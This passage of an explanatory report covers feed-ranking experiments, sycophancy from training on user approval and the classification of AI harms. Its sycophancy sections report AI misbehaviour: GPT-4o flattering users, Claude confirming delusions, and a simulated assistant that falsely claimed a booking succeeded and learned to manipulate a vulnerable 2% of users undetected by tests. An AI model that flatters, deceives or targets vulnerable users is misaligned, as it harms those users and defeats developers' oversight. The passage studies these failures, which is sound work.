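Meta's experiments and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed different things, which is a better explanation for their different results than that Meta's experiments missed a small effect. In the blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the challenge's team points out that Meta's studies gave people more content from the other side, whereas the challenge looked for content that might bridge the divide. A Democrat who sees more posts from Republicans may see more posts that annoy them. Nyhan's team could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more across all its measures,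 but it estimated that its sample could reliably detect effects on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD, which is below the challenge's result.

### The Bluesky experiment and misperceived norms

Feeds might also affect what people believe about each other. If a few very active users post most of the outrage and the ranking promotes it, other users may conclude that outrage is normal and widely accepted. William Brady, a social psychologist at Northwestern University, and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Brady said independent researchers had until then lacked "full control over the algorithms they're studying" (Northwestern University, 2026).

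*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed them in chronological order, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users and toxic posts. The engagement feed contained 5.1% more emotional, moralising and group-focused content than the chronological feed before the election and 23.1% more afterwards. This fits the Twitter audit and suggests that the pattern does not depend on one company's code.

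People on the engagement feed were about five points less accurate, on the survey's scale, at judging what others considered acceptable. After the election, they also perceived more dislike between the parties. Unexpectedly, participants thought their peers were less tolerant of toxic political posts than those peers actually were, whereas the theory suggests that a feed full of outrage should make people overestimate tolerance for it. The third feed improved accuracy but did not significantly reduce animosity. Eight weeks on any of the feeds did not detectably change how extreme people's views on issues were.

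The study does support the premise that a small minority creates the impression of widespread hostility. Only 13.6% of participants engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of that engagement.

### Well-being

No experiment that measured general well-being found that changing the ranking affected it. In Gauthier's study, switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on well-being. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured how often people reported feeling cheerful, calm or rested, and also found no effect.

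People's experiences on the platforms did change. Bluesky users with the engagement feed enjoyed the platform less after the election. In the challenge, by contrast, the alternative rankings made experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of meaningful connections, useful learning and upsetting encounters. The decline came mostly from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. News can be depressing, and these rankings may have displaced posts that people valued. The ranking that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down did not significantly worsen people's experiences, which makes it the more attractive of the two rankings that reduced polarization.

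A feed can therefore make someone briefly angry, as the Twitter audit found, without measurably affecting how they feel in general. But comparing one feed with another does not test whether social media itself harms well-being, because both groups keep using it.

### What these designs cannot measure

The lawsuits over social media addiction concern teenagers, but most of these experiments enrolled only adults, and participants in Gauthier's study were about 50 on average. The experiments' null results on well-being are therefore weak evidence that feeds don't harm teenagers.

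Another limitation is that the challenge did not change participants' phone feeds, because browser extensions work only on computers. It recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop. The effect might have been larger if the rankings had covered phones too. If half of a participant's scrolling was on a phone, and the effect grows in proportion to exposure, covering both would double the reduction in polarization to 0.054 SD, which is still small.

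*Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, describes an experiment using a phone app that resembled Twitter (now X) and showed participants altered versions of their own feeds for 28 days. Blocking political leaders' posts made people less susceptible to misinformation. But about half of the participants dropped out, and the researchers could neither alter nor record what people did on X outside the app.

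Even six months is short compared with the years many people have spent on these platforms. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, but everyone in their study was already using it. To measure the effect of the first few years, researchers would have to randomly assign new users to different feeds and follow them for years.

The most important effect these field experiments miss may be the effect of ranking on what people post. Each experiment changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users. Suppose that a platform without engagement ranking would have 10 hostile posts in every 100. Ranking rewards hostility, so creators write more hostile posts, and the figure rises to 20. The algorithm then promotes those posts, so users see 25. An experiment that gives some users a chronological feed will compare 25 with 20 and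 find a difference of 5, but the full effect of ranking is 15, because the 10 extra hostile posts that creators wrote in response to ranking appear in both groups' feeds.

Stray and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that their rankings would do more good if a platform adopted them for everyone, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write more constructively. They may be right, but creators could also learn to satisfy the classifiers without becoming more constructive. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, publishers adapted in ways that had the opposite of the effect Facebook intended.

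## Chat assistants trained on user approval

A chat assistant writes its own answers, rather than selecting from other people's posts as a feed does, and companies train it partly on whether people liked earlier answers. This can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

### How approval enters training

The program behind a chat assistant is a language model, which first learns to predict text. Its developer then shows people pairs of answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to give every answer a score r that accounts for these choices. In a common version, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

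P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Finally, the developer tunes the assistant to give answers that score well, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a version of this kind. In theory, the tuned assistant gives each answer with a probability proportional to

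original probability × e^(r/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the original model flatters the user 20% of the time and is frank otherwise. Raters prefer the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons, so it scores about 0.41 higher. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of flattery by about 58, and the assistant flatters 94% of the time. Users would seldom see the frank answer, even though raters preferred it in 40% of comparisons. With β = 0.5, the assistant would flatter 36% of the time.

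Developers usually combine several signals. A simple reward with two terms is

R = (1 − w) · q + w · u,

where q is the main score, covering things like accuracy, u is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and w is the weight on approval. If the frank answer has q = 0.7 and u = 0.5, and the flattering one has q = 0.5 and u = 0.8, the rewards are as follows.

| Weight on approval (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
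|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The frank answer has an equally clear lead on the main score in every row, but once the weight on approval passes 0.4, that lead no longer determines which answer wins.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a shift like this reached the public. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

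The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The two-term reward shows how this can happen. With w = 0.3, the frank answer still leads by 0.05. A second change that adds 0.06 to the flattering answer's reward would, alone, leave the frank answer ahead by 0.14. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.01.

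OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

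The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had probably helped cause the problem. For a similar reason, the health-care tool passed tests that measured it against medical costs.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releasing a model and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

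OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, but staff failed to recognise it in this update. How much the thumbs-up signal contributed is less certain, because OpenAI did not report testing that signal alone.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar trouble at another developer, which trained a model to predict when users of its public chatbot would give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the developer's ordinary reward model, but the developer found the predictor unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor learned to give flattery high scores. It also scored long answers above clarifying questions, which users often left unrated. The developer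 kept it only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

Approval training and engagement ranking both optimise a reaction the company can record immediately, while the harm may appear weeks later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that commercial pressure worsens the problem for assistants too, because companies want users to return. Approval should still be a better guide than clicks to what people value, because a thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement and a click may be an impulse. But an assistant has more freedom than a feed to exploit a bad signal, because it can write exactly what a particular user wants to read. Ratings from the minority of users who give them can also change the assistant for everyone, whereas a feed uses a person's clicks mainly to choose what that person sees.

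### A simulation with a vulnerable minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small public language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, a user tells a therapy chatbot that they are tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. At first all the simulated users approved of encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it. A booking assistant learned to claim that it had bought a ticket when its booking tool had failed, since the user could not see the error. In two other settings, the model learned to play down the risks of harmful acts users were considering, and to agree with extreme political views.

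The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users could be won over by harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage only them. Suppose encouragement gains one point of approval from a vulnerable user and loses one from anyone else. Encouraging everybody then lowers average approval by 0.96, while encouraging only the vulnerable 2% raises it by 0.02. Targeting them is therefore the best strategy available, but the gain is so small that a developer watching the average might never notice.

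Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same on these tests as before training. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of the trip.

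No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers chose settings where they expected harmful answers to win approval. They call one of these settings, in which users are considering harmful acts, unrealistic. In the main 2% test, the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the result held without that cue. Companies also combine approval with other signals, as OpenAI did. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce a model that identifies and exploits a vulnerable minority, but it is not evidence that any company's assistant has done so.

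### Evidence from real conversations

The simulation assumed that some users give high ratings to answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where both lead authors worked.

One study used language models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to let Claude make decisions that depend on their values. Transcripts rarely show what users did next, so the study mainly measured the potential for harm. It also counted conversations with signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them.

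Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy more directly. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The two studies give very different rates, partly because they divide by different totals.

| What the study counted | Rate | Out of | Source |
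|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 | All conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | All conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | All conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds | About 8% | Conversations about relationships and lifestyle | Sharma and colleagues |
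| Sycophantic behaviour | 9% | Requests for personal guidance | Anthropic |
| Sycophantic behaviour | 25% | Requests for guidance on relationships | Anthropic |
| Sycophantic behaviour | 38% | Requests for guidance on spirituality | Anthropic |

In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, or that they were prophets. Most often, it validated what users already believed, and they built on its answers. It seldom made up facts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found the same pattern in conversations that had gone badly wrong, where 37.5% of chatbot messages described users or their ideas as having grand significance. Researchers can use those logs to study how a spiral develops, but not to estimate how often spirals happen.

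The rates for Claude are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The rates are also imprecise. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the automatic ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The figures for harm that had occurred are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

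The same team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users seem to approve less once they notice the harm, and those with a false belief usually haven't noticed it. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker Claude. Still, these results are evidence for the assumption in the Williams simulation.

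Training on human preferences does not necessarily make an assistant worse. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses from Claude. Although users appear to like such responses, choosing the highest-scoring answers made harmful ones neither much more nor much less common.

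Anthropic has since tried to correct this sycophancy by training newer models on invented requests for relationship advice, including ones where the user pushes back. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on such requests. The company says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models.

### Effects on judgement and relationships

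Researchers can't determine from conversation records how an assistant affects people, so some have run experiments. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 language models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

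The team then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people talked to an assistant about a real conflict from their past, and the assistant either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the assistant again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

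These experiments had no neutral assistant, so the difference could exist because endorsement made people more stubborn, because disapproval made them more apologetic, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took answers meant to be neutral as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that disapproval may account for some of the difference Cheng found, though the two teams asked different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

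Effects may also build up over time. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or no assistant, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had up to 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly involving questionable choices. By the end, the sycophantic group was almost as inclined to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family. Its members also rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

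The researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result needs to be replicated. People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. The researchers' explanation is that the assistant changed the standard of comparison. People in the neutral group felt clearly better understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, with a gap of 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the sycophantic group.

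When another 500 people tried all three types of assistant without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### The receptiveness objection

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may be good manners. A person can acknowledge why a friend likes a poem and still say that it has serious flaws. Psychologists call this *receptiveness*, and there is evidence that it makes disagreements go better. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that common tests for sycophancy penalise receptiveness.

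One study scored replies to the same kind of Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used, including only replies that told the poster they were in the wrong. Its sycophancy score counted four features: validation, indirectness, positivity and acceptance of the poster's framing. Replies that scored higher on sycophancy were also more receptive, with a correlation of 0.64. When a language model rewrote human replies to be more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

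In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions that gave the same verdict. They rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the writer would be more likely to listen to them. The preference was just as strong among participants who thought the writer was in the wrong, so sympathy with the writer did not explain it. The gain was only 0.13 points for replies by language models, which were already fairly receptive.

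The objection is convincing for tests that score style. A developer who trained an assistant to do well on them could make it curt without making it more honest. The objection is weaker against the main findings on harm. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the assistant endorsed the user's behaviour, which is a difference in verdict rather than style, and Sharma's severe category requires Claude to confirm a delusion or give fabricated information. Ibrahim's three-week study is more vulnerable to the objection because its neutral assistant used a second step to remove validating language, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect warmth rather than agreement.

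The experiment with 200 people also has a weakness seen in the GPT-4o episode, because it measured which replies people liked. Keeping the verdict fixed rules out that they simply liked being told they were right. But the participants were bystanders predicting whether someone else would listen, and nobody tested whether a receptive reply changed what a person did.

Isley and colleagues propose a test that ignores tone. They give a model the same conflict twice, once as the user's own story and once in the third person, and check whether it assigns the user less blame in the first version. A score of 0.5 means no overall shift, and higher scores mean the model favours the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

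These scores look much better than Cheng's 51%, partly because the models are newer and partly because the tests differ. Cheng treats the forum's verdict as correct, but Isley's participants thought the writer was not in the wrong 27% of the time, even on posts where both the forum and a language model had said the writer was. Isley's test is also limited, because the third-person version still contains only the facts the user chose to tell, so a model that believes a one-sided story in both versions would appear independent.

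Measuring agreement separately from tone would help. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asks people to rate a chatbot's uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. In its tests, chatbots designed to be sycophantic differed greatly from other chatbots in agreement and obsequiousness, but much less in excitement.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers for support. They argue against eliminating sycophancy entirely. But other users in the discussions compared their need for ChatGPT's validation to an addiction, and Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for harm rose with a user's vulnerability. The people who value affirmation most may therefore be most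 at risk when it is uncritical.

Tone and verdict are hard to separate in practice. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, it began to favour the user, and its score on their blame test rose from 0.47 to 0.56. They got a better result by having the model answer first and then rewrite its answer more receptively without changing the verdict. This made it much more receptive, and its score was 0.48.

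Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer a mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. Users could ask the assistant to act as a coach that challenges them, and could overrule it when they disagreed. Making the mode optional avoids paternalism, but it might mainly attract people who already welcome criticism. Most participants in Ibrahim's final experiment preferred the sycophantic assistant even after trying one that challenged them.

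## How harms are classified and counted

The health-care algorithm, the engagement-ranked feed and the GPT-4o update all failed by optimising a convenient measure instead of what people needed, but a list of harms arranged by who gets hurt would put them far apart. Researchers have published dozens of harm lists. Some are organised by where a problem starts, others by what it damages, by who or what caused it, or by what the public record of an incident contains. The choice of list affects which harms people look for and count.

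### Where the problem starts

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, sort harms by the stage of development at which the problem enters. They compare two hypothetical models whose problems people might blame on "biased data". The first misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and it improves when a medical researcher adds more women's records. The second predicts how suitable job applicants are and scores women lower. Adding more women's data doesn't change this, because the model learned from skewed human ratings.

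The framework has seven sources of harm:

- **Historical bias:** the data accurately reflect a world whose patterns do harm, as when software learns from old texts to associate "nurse" with women.
- **Representation bias:** the training data contain too few examples of some group. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India.
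- **Measurement bias:** a recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real thing, or means something different for different groups.
- **Aggregation bias:** one model serves groups that need different treatment. A general language tool may read a young Chicagoan's tweet as aggressive when it quotes a local rapper.
- **Learning bias:** a technical choice widens gaps in performance. Shrinking a model to save memory, for instance, can cost it accuracy mainly on rare cases.
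- **Evaluation bias:** developers test on unrepresentative data, or with a measure that hides the failure.
- **Deployment bias:** people use a system for something its developers did not design it for, as when judges use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

Suresh and Guttag also write the process as a chain of functions. A function s selects the people in the data, r and t turn their real characteristics and outcomes, respectively, into recorded ones, f makes the prediction, k computes the test score, and h turns the prediction into a decision. Collecting more data changes s but not t, so it could not help the hiring model.

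### What the harm damages

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and grouped the harms they found into five themes. *Representational* harms demean, stereotype or erase a social group. *Allocative* harms deprive people of opportunities or money, such as a job or a loan. *Quality-of-service* harms occur when a product works worse for some people. In one study the review cites, speech recognition had an error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. *Interpersonal* harms include lost privacy, lost control and diminished well-being. *Societal* harms affect whole systems, such as politics, culture or the environment.

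The vocabulary is most settled for representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms. The reviewers started with 35 codes for those three themes, compared with 134 for interpersonal and societal harms, which cover most of what people fear from feeds and chatbots. They also warn that categories overlap and that any list can draw attention away from harms it omits.

### Who or what caused it

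*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles existing lists of AI risks. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The team coded each entry by *entity* (whether a human, an AI system or something else causes the risk), *intent* and *timing* (before or after deployment). They also sorted the entries by subject into seven domains, from discrimination to "AI system safety, failures and limitations", with 24 subdomains. The average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains.

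The repository does not record how likely or severe the risks are, so a long list of entries in one domain means only that many authors have written about it. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would apply the categories consistently.

Their definition of intent is a problem for anyone studying unintended harm. A risk is intentional if it is an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. By this definition, the longer waits that the housing analyst predicted in a memo would be intentional, even though nobody wanted them.

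### What the public record contains

The AIAAIC repository is a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, used it to build a scheme for the general public and deliberately left out causes. Their nine types of harm are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These divide into 69 specific harms, and one incident can involve several.

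Coders mark a harm as *actual* if public sources explicitly state that it happened, and as *potential* if they suggest it is reasonably likely. The label therefore depends on what journalists and others have written.

### Three cases in four schemes

The table gives one reasonable way to code the three cases. Other coders could defend different answers.

| Scheme | Health-care algorithm | Engagement-ranked feed | GPT-4o update |
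|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (Suresh and Guttag) | Measurement and evaluation bias | Measurement bias; no category for feedback loops | Measurement and evaluation bias |
| Damage (Shelby and colleagues) | Allocative | Societal and interpersonal | Interpersonal |
| Cause (Slattery and colleagues) | Human; intent unclear; after deployment | Human, AI or both; intent changes over time; after deployment | Human, AI or both; unintentional; after deployment |
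| Domain (Slattery and colleagues) | Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination and toxicity; misinformation; human-computer interaction | Human-computer interaction; AI system safety |
| Incident (Abercrombie and colleagues) | Human rights (actual); physical (potential) | Political, societal and psychological; actual or potential depending on the source | Psychological and autonomy (potential) |

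Sorting harms by origin puts all three cases under measurement bias, so an engineer who had studied one would know what to check in the others. Sorting them by the damage they cause is more useful to a health regulator, who has little reason to care about feeds.

The feed fits least well because neither feedback loops nor the commercial pressure that leads companies to optimise engagement is among Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm. They do describe development as a cycle in which a model's decisions affect later data, and they mention feedback under measurement bias. Slattery and colleagues have a subdomain for competitive pressure, but it mainly concerns developers who race to release AI systems.

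A single cause is also hard to name. In its version of the MIT codes, the AI Incident Database gives "generating harmful content" as an example of a risk that AI causes and "choosing poor training data" as one that humans cause. The GPT-4o update involved both, since the model wrote the flattery and OpenAI chose to reward it.

Intent is even harder to code. OpenAI did not expect the update to be so sycophantic, and it began to reverse the change within days, so "unintentional" seems right. The maker of the health-care algorithm could have foreseen the harm, but there is no public evidence that it did. The harm from Facebook's 2018 ranking change may have been unexpected at launch, but once internal reports had described it, it was an expected result of leaving the ranking in place, at least to the people who read them. Giving the Facebook case a single code means ignoring either the change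 over time or the differences between employees.

The distinction between actual and potential harm has a similar weakness. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the health-care algorithm passed over sick Black patients, but not that this made anyone's illness worse, so the physical harm is only potential. Yet a newspaper article that blamed a feed algorithm for polarization would be enough for a coder to mark that harm as actual, even though the experimental results are mixed.

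### How incident databases work

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors decide whether to accept it and group reports about the same event under one incident number. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the database's guide for editors defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" implicating an AI system. No court or investigator has to confirm the allegation, and most of the recent titles contain a word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly". Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses a stricter test for AI harm, under which an identifiable entity must have suffered a harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The AI Incident Database acknowledges that some of its incidents do not pass that test.

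AIAAIC also takes public submissions, and it accepts court records and research as well as press reports. It listed more than 1,500 incidents and issues in 2024, and *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) calls it the largest crowdsourced collection.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to find events in the news, so it needs no submissions. AI labels each event and writes a short justification. The monitor includes hazards as well as incidents, and the hazard category is broad. Entries from November 2026 include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components.

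These rules produce very different totals. The OECD monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up about 630 from three weeks earlier, or nearly 30 a day. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, fewer than two a day. The OECD figure can't be read as a number of accidents because it also includes forecasts and lobbying.

### How well coders agree

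Researchers often measure agreement between two coders with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both used by the number either used. If one coder tags an incident as psychological and political, and the other tags it as psychological and financial, they share one label out of three, so the index is 0.33.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports an average agreement index of 0.71 among three coders who labelled five security incidents, and about 0.55 between ChatGPT and the human coders. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classified how organisations respond to incidents. Agreement between two people was 0.66, while a language model's agreement was 0.76 with one of them and 0.81 with the other. The two people's agreement varied greatly by category and fell to 0.17 for protections against conflicts of interest. A model that agrees with people can share their mistakes,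 and neither study tested labels for harm.

Abercrombie and colleagues tested their harm labels over nine rounds, with more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, and revised their definitions where annotators disagreed. But the annotators all belonged to the group that wrote the taxonomy, so the test can't show how well other people would apply the labels.

High raw agreement can also be misleading when nearly every case belongs in one category. Suppose two coders each mark 97% of incidents as happening after deployment, choosing at random. They will agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

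κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they actually agree on 95% of cases, kappa is only 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The example is close to the real data. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to apply the MIT codes to the AI Incident Database. The model first summarises and classifies each incident, then rates its severity without seeing the original commentary, because including the commentary had led to errors. In spot checks, the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The table compares the resulting codes for 988 incidents with those that Slattery and colleagues gave to published lists of risks.

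| Code | Published lists of risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 42% | 71% |
| Caused by humans | 38% | 28% |
| Other or unclear cause | 21% | 1% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |

Almost none of the incidents fall into the "other" category for cause, which includes harm from the interaction of people and machines. This may be because news stories usually concern specific events, whose causes are easier to identify, but a language model may also assign a single cause where a careful reader would not. Both sets of figures describe what people have written about, not how often each kind of harm occurs.

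### Trends in the totals

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures quoted by Globaia. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports 148 additions from May to July 2026, up from 108 in the three months to January, which Atherton covered in an earlier roundup. By mid-November, the incident numbers had reached 1828. Totals for past years also change because editors keep adding old incidents, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out.

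Deliberate abuse makes up a growing share of recorded incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's current tracker classifies about half of all incidents as intentional, compared with 42% in the older set of 988, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Accidents have not necessarily become rarer, because some may go unreported when, for example, a patient never finds out that an algorithm passed them over. A faked video of a politician selling cryptocurrency is more likely to make the news because it has an obvious victim and is an easy story to write.

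### What the counts cannot show

The number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that get recorded.

The databases count incidents but don't measure how much AI is used, so a rising count doesn't show whether each use has become riskier. Suppose recorded incidents rise from 100 to 362 a year while the share of incidents that gets recorded stays the same. If use of AI doubled over that time, each use became 81% more likely to cause harm, but if use grew tenfold, each became 64% less likely to. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the volume of news is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

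The share of harms that gets recorded also varies with the attention of journalists and editors. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and they make up more than half of the entries on political influence. Atherton explains that reports of faked election videos there prompted a search through older local coverage, and warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. A company's fame probably matters as well. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook each accounted for 6% of incidents in the database.

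*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That is plausible for frauds and crashes, but for the effects of feeds the lower bound is close to zero and is almost no use to policymakers. None of the ten groups in Atherton's roundup is for feed ranking.

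Shelby and colleagues note that societal harms do not necessarily arise from a single incident. The change in warmth between the parties that Piccardi and colleagues measured on X was too small for any user to notice and report, and had no date or identifiable victim. Researchers could detect it only by comparing large groups of people. A feed's effects can enter a database once they lead to an event, such as a lawsuit or a death, but the entry describes one person's case, not the average effect on everyone else.

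Even a dramatic entry may provide little evidence about a particular system change. In one incident added in 2026, GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt. The database dates the incident to 28 March 2025, four weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update, even though it sounds like a consequence of that update.

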